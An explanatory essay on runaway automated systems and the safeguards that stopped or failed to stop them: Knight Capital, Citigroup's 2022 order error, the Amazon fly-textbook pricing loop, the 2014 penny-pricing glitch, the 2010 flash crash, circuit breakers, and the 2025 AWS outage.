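Schapiro asked the meeting whether a "blunter but simpler" tool might be best. SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology* records that the panelists agreed simplicity was important, but wanted several layers of thresholds, and time for communication and explanation before anyone was cut off. Knight's case suggests a problem with allowing that time. The exchange called the firm several times and gave it time to explain, but Knight had no explanation. A switch that has to wait for an explanation will be slowest when nobody understands the failure.

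Rule 15c3-5 did not require a kill switch by name, although a linked capital limit has much the same effect. The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, which took effect in January 2018, explicitly required firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all their outstanding orders on every market immediately. A firm with this ability may still be slow to use it.

### Citigroup's partial block

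Citigroup's trading error on 2 May 2022 shows how much can depend on both safeguards and people. A trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but made an input error and created one worth $444 billion. In May 2024, two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, published their findings and fined the firm a total of about £62 million.

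Citigroup's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of the basket, or 57 percent. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order.

Unlike Power Peg, this algorithm had a working stopping rule and would have stopped once it had sold everything in the basket, but the basket was thousands of times too large. The blocks removed more than half of the error, but the remaining $189 billion was still over 3,000 times what the trader had meant to sell and could have done enormous damage. The trader then cancelled the order, which kept more than 99 percent of that remainder off the market.

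The cancellation came in time partly because the algorithm was built to sell gradually, but it had still sold about 24 times the intended amount. The regulators criticized Citigroup for having no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket, and for letting the trader override a pop-up warning without reading all the alerts in it. Citigroup's system did display warnings, whereas Knight's staff had to memorize PMON's limits to see that they had been exceeded.

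## How two Amazon pricing rules took a textbook to $23.7 million

In early April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory in Berkeley, California, went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 textbook by Peter Lawrence on how fruit flies develop. The book was out of print. Amazon listed 15 used copies, the cheapest at $35.54, and two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 shipping. Within ten days, the more expensive new copy was listed at $23,698,655.93.

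Nearly everything known about the case comes from Eisen's *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a blog post he wrote after watching the book's page. Both sellers' pricing rules worked as designed, but the process ran away because each rule based its price on the other's. Knight Capital's order router, by contrast, ran away because a bug made a program lose its count.

### One round a day

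The sellers called themselves profnath and bordeebook. When Eisen reloaded the page the next day, both copies cost nearly $2.8 million, within $5,000 of each other. By that evening bordeebook's price had risen again to $3,536,675.57. Eisen noticed that this was 1.270589 times profnath's price, the same ratio as on the first day.

He soon worked out both rules. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook reset its own to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

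Either rule would have stopped changing its seller's price at once if the other seller's price had been fixed. If bordeebook had kept its price at $10.00, profnath would have moved to $9.98 and stayed there. An employee of either seller who checked that seller's rule would have found it working correctly, because the fault was in the combination of the two rules and neither seller controlled both.

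Eisen could only guess why the sellers had chosen these rules. He thought profnath probably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Bordeebook's rule set its price 27 percent above profnath's, and Eisen's preferred explanation was that bordeebook did not have the book. It had far more customer ratings than profnath, so it could list a copy it did not own and hope that a buyer would pay extra for a trusted seller. If an order came in, it would buy profnath's copy and send it on, and the markup would cover the cost.

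The guess is plausible, but a simpler one is that bordeebook charged more to suggest a better copy or a better class of shop. The bookseller Dan Gregory (2011), in *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, describes overpricing as a common shortcut among sellers who know little about books. Under either explanation, bordeebook's rule made sense as long as profnath's price didn't depend on bordeebook's.

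### The multiplication

In one full round, profnath multiplies bordeebook's price by 0.9983 and bordeebook multiplies the result by 1.270589. The combined factor is

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

so each round raised the price by almost 27 percent, and the price doubled about every 2.9 rounds.

Eisen's figures fit this closely. Eight rounds from $3,536,675.57 give about $23,698,700, within $50 of the peak he recorded, and rounding in the two factors can explain the difference. The pace also fits. Solon (2011) gives bordeebook's price on the first day as $2,198,177.95, ten rounds before the peak, and Eisen watched the page for ten days, from 8 to 18 April, according to CNN's *Amazon seller lists book at $23,698,655.93* (2011).

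Nobody recorded when the climb began. If bordeebook started at $134.97, its price after the listing later fell back to an ordinary level, reaching the peak would have taken about 51 rounds. At one round a day, that is about seven weeks, which puts the start in late February. Halving the starting price adds only three rounds. On this timetable, bordeebook's price passed $1,000 in early March and stayed above that for about six weeks without either seller correcting it.

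The sellers had weeks to notice only because their rules ran once a day. By 2018, the average price on Amazon changed every ten minutes, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the research. At that rate, the same 51 rounds would take eight and a half hours.

The general condition is simple. If one seller always charges a times the other's price, and the other charges b times the first's, then a starting price q becomes

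q × (ab)ⁿ

after n rounds. If ab is greater than 1 the price explodes, and if it is less than 1 the price shrinks towards zero. Only a product of exactly 1 keeps it steady. How reasonable a and b look separately doesn't matter, and a small discount cannot offset a large markup.

A floor, a ceiling or an added constant can change the outcome. The table shows what would happen if profnath kept its rule and faced four different competitors, each starting at $100.

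| Competitor's rule | What happens to the competitor's price |
| --- | --- |
| 1.270589 times profnath's price | Doubles every 2.9 rounds |
| 0.9983 times profnath's price | Halves about every 204 rounds |
| $5 more than profnath's price | Creeps up towards about $2,941 |
| 1.270589 times profnath's price, but never above $500 | Reaches $500 in seven rounds and stays there |

The flat $5 markup in the third row leads to a surprisingly high price. The price settles only when profnath's 0.17 percent discount is worth $5, at $5 ÷ 0.0017, or about $2,941. Getting even halfway there would take more than a year of daily rounds. Adding a constant gives a stable price only if the product of the multipliers is below 1. If the product is above 1, the price keeps growing, and adding $5 a round makes it grow slightly faster.

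For most pairs of rules, the product of the two multipliers is probably below 1, because most sellers want to undercut each other. Gregory writes that sellers usually compete book prices down, often to a penny, and then make their money on shipping. The penny acts as a floor. The price of *The Making of a Fly* rose instead because one of its two sellers wanted to charge more than the other.

### Who noticed?

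The price peaked on 18 April. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, which is 1.27059 times as much. Eisen wrote that "somebody ultimately noticed", but he quotes neither seller and doesn't say how he knew, so this is an inference from the drop. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) says that profnath noticed, but it retells Eisen's story and gives no further evidence.

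Eisen is probably right. Under its usual rule, profnath would have charged about $23.66 million that day, and the rule doesn't explain the drop to $106.23. An automatic price ceiling is possible but unlikely. Profnath had charged about $18.65 million the day before, so the ceiling would have had to be between $18.65 million and $23.66 million, and it is hard to see why a bookseller would choose a limit like $20 million. A ceiling would also normally hold the price at the limit rather than return it to a sensible level.

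A second alternative is harder to exclude. The software may have briefly failed to detect bordeebook's copy and undercut another listing. An odd figure like $106.23 looks more like the output of a formula than a price someone typed in. But a person who noticed the problem might have fixed it by basing the formula on a different copy.

Eisen's post can't have prompted the correction, because he published it three days later. But he had already sent Lawrence a picture of the page and discussed it with other people, and any of them could have written to a seller.

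If a human intervened, it took only one person at one seller. Nobody had to correct bordeebook's price, because the same rule that had raised it also lowered it, so the drop is no evidence that anyone at bordeebook noticed anything.

The correction reset the price, but if both rules stayed in place, the product of their multipliers was still above 1 and the price was bound to climb again. Anderson found it back up to $237.19 on 23 April, a rise of about 15 percent a day, compared with almost 27 before. At one round a day, the old rules would have taken bordeebook's price to about $349 by then, so something else must have changed. According to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011), profnath had dropped out by 26 April, and bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy while another shop was selling a better one for $197.67.

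It is unclear why profnath dropped out the second time. It may have changed its rule, withdrawn the book, or sold its copy, in which case the second climb ended because profnath ran out of stock. A sale could also have ended the first climb, since bordeebook would have had no profnath price to follow. But a sale became less likely as the price rose. Without one, the climb would have continued until somebody noticed or the price reached the maximum that Amazon's price field could hold, if it had one.

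Staff at Knight noticed the trouble within minutes and spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing it. The fly book's problem would have taken seconds to diagnose, because anyone can see that a textbook shouldn't cost $1 million, so nearly all the time passed before anyone noticed. Victor Rosenman, whose company Feedvisor sells pricing software, told CNN that a seller with more than 100 items cannot watch each price by hand. He also called the lack of a price ceiling "a very basic mistake".

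### A penny floor that did not limit the loss

The two pricing rules set no maximum for the fly book's price, but the increases did almost no harm. No account reports a sale at any of the million-dollar prices. Anyone who wanted the book could buy a used copy, and the sellers lost at most the sale of a new one.

Unlike the textbook case, a pricing fault in December 2014 had a firm limit on the price but caused heavy losses. RepricerExpress, a company in Derry, Northern Ireland, sold software that automatically kept its customers' Amazon prices competitive. From about 7 to 8 p.m. on Friday 12 December, the software cut the prices of thousands of items on Amazon's British site to as little as a penny. Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* (2014) put the number of affected sellers at around 2,000. The 75 million in its headline is an estimate from Feedvisor, a competitor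 of RepricerExpress.

The price could not go below a penny, but each order at that price cost the seller almost the full value of the goods. The video games retailer Go2Games told Channel 4 News, in *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), that it had shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers had paid £146.59. In The Guardian's *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas as glitch cuts prices*, the toy seller Martin Le Corre says he had 1,600 orders by the end of the hour and that people were buying 10, 50 or 100 copies of everything. Absurdly low prices attract buyers, unlike absurdly high ones, and some of these buyers were spreading the news on Twitter.

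It isn't clear that the prices fell through a loop like the one between profnath and bordeebook. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) describes "a self-reinforcing loop" that repriced goods down to a penny, but RepricerExpress said only that it had sent Amazon incorrect prices, and two days later it was still looking for the cause. Ordinary undercutting would have been too slow, since two sellers who each undercut the other by 0.17 percent would need about 2,700 rounds to get from £100 to a penny. Because so many unrelated products fell within an hour, a single fault in the software that set all their prices seems more likely. In that case, the runaway process was the selling, which continued automatically while the wrong prices remained.

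According to Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?*, the software was meant never to price an item below a minimum set by the seller, but it somehow failed to apply that minimum. The same software ran both the pricing rule and the limit on it, so one fault could break both.

The sellers' losses ended in different ways. Le Corre took his shop offline after a competitor phoned to ask if he knew that all his listings were priced at a penny. Another seller, Stuart Cameron, said he ran out of stock in under two hours. For the rest, RepricerExpress had to correct the prices. Its chief executive, Brendan Doherty, said in a statement published by ChannelX (2014) that new prices were correct within about an hour of the first report, but that restoring the old ones took a few more hours. The company's emails to customers, which Channel 4 News printed, show that it was still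 replacing incorrect prices at 11:08 p.m.

Correcting the prices did not stop the losses, because many sellers kept their stock in Amazon's warehouses, where a second automated process packed and shipped customers' orders. Judith Blackford, who ran a fancy dress shop, phoned Amazon that night and found the support line closed until morning. Stephen Palmer told The Guardian that he called to stop an order for 59 mobile phones at a penny each, but Amazon's distribution centre marked it as dispatched 24 hours later. Sellers who packed their own orders had time to see the mistake and cancel.

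Amazon said it had cancelled the vast majority of the orders, but more than £30,000 worth of goods ordered by Le Corre's customers was already marked as dispatched and could not be recovered. According to Derry Daily's *Derry Company in More Trouble Over 1p Amazon Pricing Error* (2014), Amazon refused to compensate the sellers and told them to take the matter up with the software company.

### Price limits outside the pricing software

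Amazon already had its own safeguard that could have caught both the fly book's price and the penny prices. By January 2014 it was deactivating listings whose prices looked like errors, as EcommerceBytes reported in *Amazon Feature Helps Avoid Costly Pricing Errors* (2014). Sellers could turn this protection off, but after the fault Doherty advised them to leave it on.

The week before the RepricerExpress fault, Amazon had told its British sellers that from 14 January 2015 they could no longer opt out of all the pricing checks at once, according to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*. They could set a minimum and a maximum price for each product. If they did not, Amazon would apply its own default rules and deactivate any listing that seemed wrong.

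A deactivated listing cannot sell, so this guard limits the seller's loss as well as the price. It protects the seller better than a floor that keeps the item on sale at the lowest permitted price. It is also independent of the repricing software, as long as the software cannot change the limits. Practical Ecommerce speculated that Amazon might let only sellers, not repricing programs, set the minimum and maximum fields.

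If bordeebook had set a maximum of $500 and its price had started at $134.97, Amazon would have taken the copy off sale within a week. Amazon's default rules might have done less well than a maximum based on the seller's knowledge of the book. RepricerExpress' *Additional Safety Measures to Avoid Amazon Pricing Errors* says that Amazon bases its defaults on each product's past prices and doesn't disclose the limits. A later Amazon notice, *Potential pricing errors offer deactivation notification in Pricing Health*, adds a comparison with the price of the Featured Offer, the one that Amazon shows buyers first. Both tests make sense for a sudden error, but a price that rises 27 percent a day soon has a history of high prices, and the only other new copy of *The Making of a Fly* was part of the same loop.

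The alternative is to check prices by hand. Gregory's shop did this for hundreds of thousands of books, but it took so much time that the shop could not afford to sell a book for less than $10. People also make mistakes. The economists Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues point out that a manager who overrides a pricing algorithm may prevent the effects of a flawed calculation or may simply be overconfident.

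### How pricing rules interact now

Automatic pricing was common on Amazon a few years after the fly book. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, cites research that identified hundreds of sellers whose prices strongly suggested they were using an algorithm. *Pricing Algorithms Out of the Box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2025) surveys the industry and describes pricing tools ranging from fixed rules to programs that learn from experience.

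Repricing tools usually lower prices at first. The economist Leon Musolff found in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* that firms lowered their prices by 16.93 percent when they started using these tools, and that market prices fell by 9.67 percent. Rules with a product below 1 should have this effect. Software companies responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly return to a high price in the hope that competitors will follow. Prices then fall gradually and jump back up in a cycle. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, a resetting strategy eventually raised market prices by 11.4 percent. Such cycles were still rare in Musolff's data.

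A resetting rule prevents a collapse without anyone having to notice it. The seller gains from this, but buyers pay more. Much of the recent research is about how far prices can rise when every rule is stable and stays within its limits.

Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, tested this with 966 people, who built pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial ones. Each rule competed against one other for 50 periods, during which its owner could not change it. The seller with the lower price made the sale. A rule could match, undercut or exceed the other's price by a chosen amount, so participants could easily have built a pair whose prices climbed like profnath's and bordeebook's. But prices had to lie between 2 and 10, and every rule included an instruction to go to the maximum, go to the minimum or keep the current price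 if it computed a price outside that range.

With these boundaries, prices could not rise without limit, and they mostly settled after about ten periods. A short warning about price wars on the dashboard raised average prices. Prices were highest when the dashboard explained that both sellers would profit from matching each other's prices, starting at 10, and offered a button that filled in the rule. Access to a chatbot that gave neutral advice made no significant difference.

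Prices can also end up too high when no pricing rule refers to a competitor. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, analysed firms that repeatedly estimate demand from their own past prices and sales, then choose the price that looks most profitable. Each firm ignores its competitors, so it mistakes their effect on its sales for the effect of its own price. If the firms begin by trying similar prices on the same side of the competitive level, their prices can settle above that level, and in symmetric cases can reach the price a monopolist would charge. This mathematical result is supported by simulations, some of them calibrated to a rental housing market.

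Research cited in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* found that in German towns with two competing petrol stations, margins rose by 28 percent when both adopted pricing software. Margins did not change at stations without a local competitor.

Margins that stay 28 percent higher may cost buyers far more than a $23.7 million textbook that nobody buys, and they are much harder to notice. Hillenbrand and colleagues also had language models build pricing rules and compete with each other on the same dashboard. Models without reasoning tended to undercut their competitor and ended up with low prices. Reasoning models often matched their competitor and ended up with substantially higher prices than the human participants.

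## The 2010 flash crash and the five-second pause that interrupted it

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then mostly recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, for the day. As with the two Amazon sellers, automated rules were reacting to one another. But an automatic guard in one of the markets paused trading for five seconds, and prices there began to recover soon afterwards.

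The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. The commissions themselves took no position on its findings.

### A program that sold by volume

Investors were already nervous about Greece's debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The seller, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, owned shares and wanted to protect itself against a further fall.

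The company gave the job to a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Such a target normally makes a large seller more careful, because the program slows down when few people are trading. This relies on the assumption that heavy trading means plenty of willing buyers. Within the previous year, the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of another large sale, using a mix of manual trading and programs that also took account of price and time. On 6 May the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

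The program's own sales added to the volume that set its pace. By itself this would have mattered little, since counting its own sales would have raised its pace by only about 10 percent. But many of its buyers were fast traders who soon resold the contracts, and each resale added to the volume too. In a simplified model, other business produces B contracts of trading a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to k contracts of trading in total, including the program's own sale. The volume in minute t is then

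Vₜ = B + 0.09k × Vₜ₋₁

If k is 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times B. If k is more than about 11, both volume and the program's sales grow every minute. Similarly, the fly book's price kept rising once the product of two multipliers passed 1. The staff report gives no figure for k, but it found that the program sold faster as volume rose, even though the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders.

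### The seconds before the pause

High-frequency trading firms buy and sell in fractions of a second and rarely hold a position for long. They bought some of the program's contracts and within minutes were trying to resell them. From 2:41 through 2:44, the E-mini's price fell about 3 percent. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold matching shares, which spread the decline to the stock market.

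With other buyers scarce, the fast traders mostly passed the same contracts back and forth, which the CFTC and SEC staff called a "hot-potato" effect. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the total volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts.

These figures imply a total volume of about 55,000 contracts in 14 seconds. Those seconds alone would have added 9 percent of that, or nearly 5,000 contracts, to the program's target for the next minute. Meanwhile, the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to about 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of that morning's level, so volume no longer indicated how much the market could absorb.

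### Five seconds

At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini under a safeguard called Stop Logic, which was built to interrupt cascades of stop orders. A stop order to sell takes effect once the price falls to a level the trader has chosen. If many traders have placed such orders, one sale can push the price down to the next trader's level and set off another. Stop Logic checks whether triggered orders would take the price outside a preset range. If they would, the exchange briefly stops matching buyers with sellers but keeps accepting new orders, which gives buyers time to arrive.

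Trading resumed at 2:45:33. According to the staff report, selling pressure had eased and interest in buying had grown, so prices stabilized and soon began to rise. Slides for a regulators' meeting that month, published by the SEC (2010), also date the start of the rebound to the pause.

The best evidence that the pause helped is a chart from CME Group, which owns the exchange, comparing the E-mini with the equivalent investment in the stock market. The two fell almost in step until the pause, when the E-mini stopped falling while the stock market, which had no such safeguard, continued to fall steeply. CME Group had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and Stop Logic triggers only after prices have moved sharply, when bargain hunters may be about to step in anyway. But if bargain hunters alone had ended the fall, they would probably have appeared in both markets at about the same time.

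It is hard to say what would have stopped the decline without the pause. Low prices might have attracted buyers a few minutes later, or the sell program might have finished. But when the pause began, the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, many times the number buyers were offering to take.

The pause interrupted the cascade, but the sell program continued until about 2:51, when it finished selling all 75,000 contracts. It had sold about 35,000 before the pause, at roughly 2,700 a minute. It sold the rest in about six minutes, more than twice as fast, while prices were rising. CME Group (2010) also noted that the company made more than half of its sales during the rally.

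Unlike Power Peg, which had lost its count of filled shares, this program had a working count and followed it. But the count was unrelated to the sales' effect on the price. The program would have sold the same 75,000 contracts in a calm market or a collapsing one, and the harm depended on how many buyers there were.

### Individual shares

The disorder in individual shares lasted longer. The market-wide circuit breakers of the time, introduced after the 1987 crash, did not trigger because they required the Dow to fall 10 percent, or 20 percent after 2:30 p.m. The New York Stock Exchange could slow trading in a single share whose price had moved sharply, but orders could then go to other exchanges that were still trading at full speed.

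Many trading firms had their own automatic safeguards, which paused their programs when prices moved too far. Staff then had to check whether the prices were real and decide whether to resume trading. Each pause protected the firm but also removed its offers from the market, so the next seller found fewer buyers and got a worse price. The exchange's pause in E-mini trading didn't have this effect because it stopped buyers and sellers at the same time.

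For some shares, the only quotes left were stub quotes. Market makers had to quote a price at all times, and when they did not want to trade, they posted one they expected nobody to accept, such as a penny to buy or $100,000 to sell. Orders to trade at any available price then reached these quotes, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a penny.

By about 3 p.m. most shares were back at ordinary prices. CFTC and SEC staff attributed the recovery to market participants returning after they had time to check their data and systems. People were therefore largely responsible for ending this part of the crash, although no one person halted it.

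The exchanges also agreed to cancel trades made at prices more than 60 percent away from those just before the disorder. Nearly 21,000 trades were canceled, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. An investor whose shares had sold at half their earlier price had to accept the loss, because a 50 percent drop was below the threshold.

### The dispute over causes

CME Group objected to the emphasis on the sell program. It argued that the orders were a legitimate hedge, entered in small quantities, and made up less than 9 percent of trading while the program ran. That share is a weak defence, since the program was designed to take a fixed share of trading volume it was helping to inflate. But the program was selling into a market that was already falling, and it did not prevent the recovery.

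The role of the fast traders is also disputed. A 2014 CFTC report concluded that they did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of other participants.

In April 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with fraud and market manipulation. He had modified commercial software to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing, which makes it look as if more people want to sell than really do. On the day of the crash these orders came to about $200 million, and the software replaced or modified them 19,000 times. The CFTC considered him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between buy and sell orders. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016. However, he had switched off his main spoofing program at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest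 part of the fall, so at most he helped weaken the market beforehand.

Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, that there was "no one culprit", and the later case against Sarao fits that view better than the view that one party was to blame. Who pushed the price down makes little difference to how the fall in the E-mini ended, because Stop Logic would have paused trading in any case.

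### Bostrom's reading

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the crash as an early example in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. He wrote that a program will keep following an instruction after the assumption behind it has failed, as the sell program did when volume no longer reflected the supply of buyers. He also wrote that automation helped both to cause the crash and to end it. He argued that the pause was automatic because someone had correctly foreseen that such an event could happen too fast for people to respond.

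Bostrom is right about the speed. The E-mini fell more than 5 percent in the four and a half minutes before the pause. In the Knight incident two years later, the exchange took about that long to make its first phone call, and the trading went on for another 40 minutes.

The exchange had prepared for chains of stop orders, but not for a huge sale paced by trading volume or for fast traders passing contracts among themselves. The five-second pause still worked because it was triggered by where the price was about to go, whatever the cause. Its designers only had to anticipate a sharp price move, which is much easier than anticipating everything that could cause one.

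The placement of the pause also mattered, because individual shares had no equivalent and trading in them remained disorderly. The trading firms had correctly anticipated that their programs might receive bad data or face wild prices, and their safeguards worked as designed, but few had reason to plan for many firms pausing at once.

### Circuit breakers since 2010

CME Group urged regulators to require brief pauses and uniform price limits across all stock markets. Within weeks of the crash, the exchanges began pausing trading in any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10 percent or more in five minutes. These circuit breakers were still in force on the day of Knight's failure. Their weakness was that a stock had to trade at a bad price before they took effect.

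In 2012 the SEC approved their replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, which blocks such trades in advance. It sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, and no exchange may execute a trade outside that band. Regulators also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market and based them on the S&P 500 instead of the Dow.

| Guard | Trigger | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
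| Single-share band | Price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds (the band is 5 percent either way for most large companies) | Five-minute pause in that share |
| Market-wide, levels 1 and 2 | S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 percent from the previous close | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| Market-wide, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20 percent | Trading ends for the day |

CME Group later added a second safeguard to its markets, which responds to how fast a price moves. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* explains that, after a pause, the exchange calculates the price at which trading would resume. If that price falls inside a widened range, the market reopens. Otherwise, the exchange waits another interval and checks again, up to a maximum number of rounds. A fixed five-second pause was enough in 2010, but this design can allow more time when buyers are slow to return.

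Flash crashes have continued despite the new guards. Min and Borch write in *Systemic failures and organizational risk* that smaller ones have been frequent since 2010, and they regard crashes caused by interacting algorithms as a new type of systemic risk. On 24 August 2015, the single-share bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. The pauses may have made matters worse, because a fund is hard to value when some of the shares it holds are not trading.

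A pause also does little to stop a fall when investors have reasons to sell. On 5 August 2024, amid fears about the American economy, South Korea's main share index fell more than 8 percent and the exchange halted all trading for 20 minutes. The index still closed 8.8 percent down. The halt gave buyers time to arrive, but few of them thought the price was a mistake, whereas the buyers of E-minis in 2010 did.

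Two months earlier, the American single-share guard had failed. On 3 June 2024 the data service that publishes the bands for shares listed in New York sent out wrong ones, apparently because of a software update. The faulty bands wrongly paused trading in as many as 40 shares. Shares in Berkshire Hathaway, the investor Warren Buffett's company, briefly appeared at about $185 each, down from more than $600,000. The exchange cancelled the mistaken Berkshire trades. The data service fixed the problem by switching to a backup centre that was still running the old software, although going back to old software had spread the fault to seven more servers at Knight.

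## The AWS outage of October 2025, an overload that outlasted its cause

Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, emptied the network address record of a database that many other AWS services rely on. Engineers restored the record at 2:25 a.m., but the system that managed Amazon's physical servers then fell so far behind that it stopped making progress. It recovered only after engineers reduced its workload and restarted some of its machines, and it was not managing every server again until 5:28 a.m., three hours after engineers had restored the record.

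This was a metastable failure, a computer system failure that sustains itself after its trigger is gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for a pattern that engineers already knew by names such as retry storms and death spirals. Typically, a trigger such as a burst of traffic overloads a system, and a sustaining effect, most often request retries, then keeps it overloaded.

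### How repeated requests sustain an overload

Borrill (2026), in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, restates the standard example of a server that can handle 300 requests a second and receives 280. The programs sending these requests wait a limited time for an answer and, if none comes, send the request once more. Retrying is usually sensible because most faults are brief and the second attempt works.

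Suppose the server slows down for a few seconds. Requests pile up in its queue, answers arrive too late, and the senders repeat every request, so the server now receives 560 a second. Even after it returns to full speed, it can handle only 300 a second, so the queue stays full. The server works at capacity, but nearly all its answers go to programs that have stopped waiting and already resent their requests.

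At 280 requests a second, this server can therefore work normally or stay overloaded, depending on what happened earlier. Once overloaded, it stays that way until new requests fall below 150 a second, because 150 requests sent twice make 300. After the queue has cleared, the server can handle 280 again.

A system is called vulnerable if it can handle its normal load but could not recover from an overload while receiving that load. A server can be vulnerable even with plenty of spare capacity. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) studied such failures at many companies in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. Their slides include an example of a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Background work briefly cuts its capacity to 600, repeated requests raise the load to 1,400, and the server stays overloaded after its capacity returns to 1,000.

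Companies choose to run systems in this state because it is much cheaper. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If the operator adds a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90 percent of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, the database faces ten times the load it can handle.

Every program in the 280-request example has a stopping rule, which is to send a request twice and then give up. The overload continues anyway because new requests keep arriving, and each of those is also sent twice. Similarly, an engineer who checked either of the fly book's two pricing rules alone would have found nothing wrong.

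### The empty address record

Nearly all public information about the cause of the October outage comes from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). AWS was describing its own failure, but the account is detailed and includes some unflattering facts.

DynamoDB is a database service that programs find through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into numerical addresses. The outage affected Amazon's Northern Virginia region, its most popular according to InfoQ (2025). DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of address records there, which automation keeps up to date. One program, the Planner, regularly makes a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply the plans, so the system can survive the loss of one copy.

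The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, which was true at the time. Unusual delays then held it up.
2. The Planner made many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
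4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up, which deletes very old plans. It deleted the plan that the first had just applied, and with it every address in the record.

This happened at 11:48 p.m. It also left the records in such an inconsistent state that none of the three Enactors could apply another plan, so the automation could not repair the damage.

By 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after the failure began, engineers had traced it to DNS. By 1:15, about an hour and a half after the start, they had a partial fix that restored some of the internal tools they needed for the rest of the repair. By 2:25 they had restored all the records, 2 hours and 37 minutes after the failure began. Up to this point there had been no runaway process, because the automation had made a single error and then stopped working.

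### The overload that followed

EC2 is Amazon's service for renting out virtual computers, called instances, that run on its physical servers. A system named DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM) keeps a temporary record, called a lease, for each physical server and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. A server whose lease has expired keeps running its existing instances but cannot accept new ones.

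The checks needed DynamoDB, so they began failing at 11:48 p.m., and leases gradually expired over the next two and a half hours. When DynamoDB became available again at 2:25 a.m., DWFM began to establish new leases. But so many servers needed one that the attempts timed out before DWFM could finish them. It then queued further attempts for the same servers, adding to the backlog.

AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". This matches *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), which defines a metastable failure as a self-sustaining congestive collapse that continues after the stressor has gone. In this outage, the repeated attempts came mostly from Amazon's own recovery work, whereas in the standard example they come from the server's users.

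Amazon had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers moved cautiously to avoid causing new problems, and tried several measures before finding one that worked. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected DWFM machines. The restarts emptied the queues, which shortened the processing time enough for new leases to succeed.

| Pacific time | Event | Time since the address repair |
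| --- | --- | --- |
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's address record is empty | |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the records | 0 |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers throttle DWFM's work and begin restarts | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 5:28 a.m. | Every physical server has a lease | 3 hours 3 minutes |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings reach new instances at normal speed | 8 hours 11 minutes |
| 1:50 p.m. | EC2 works normally | 11 hours 25 minutes |

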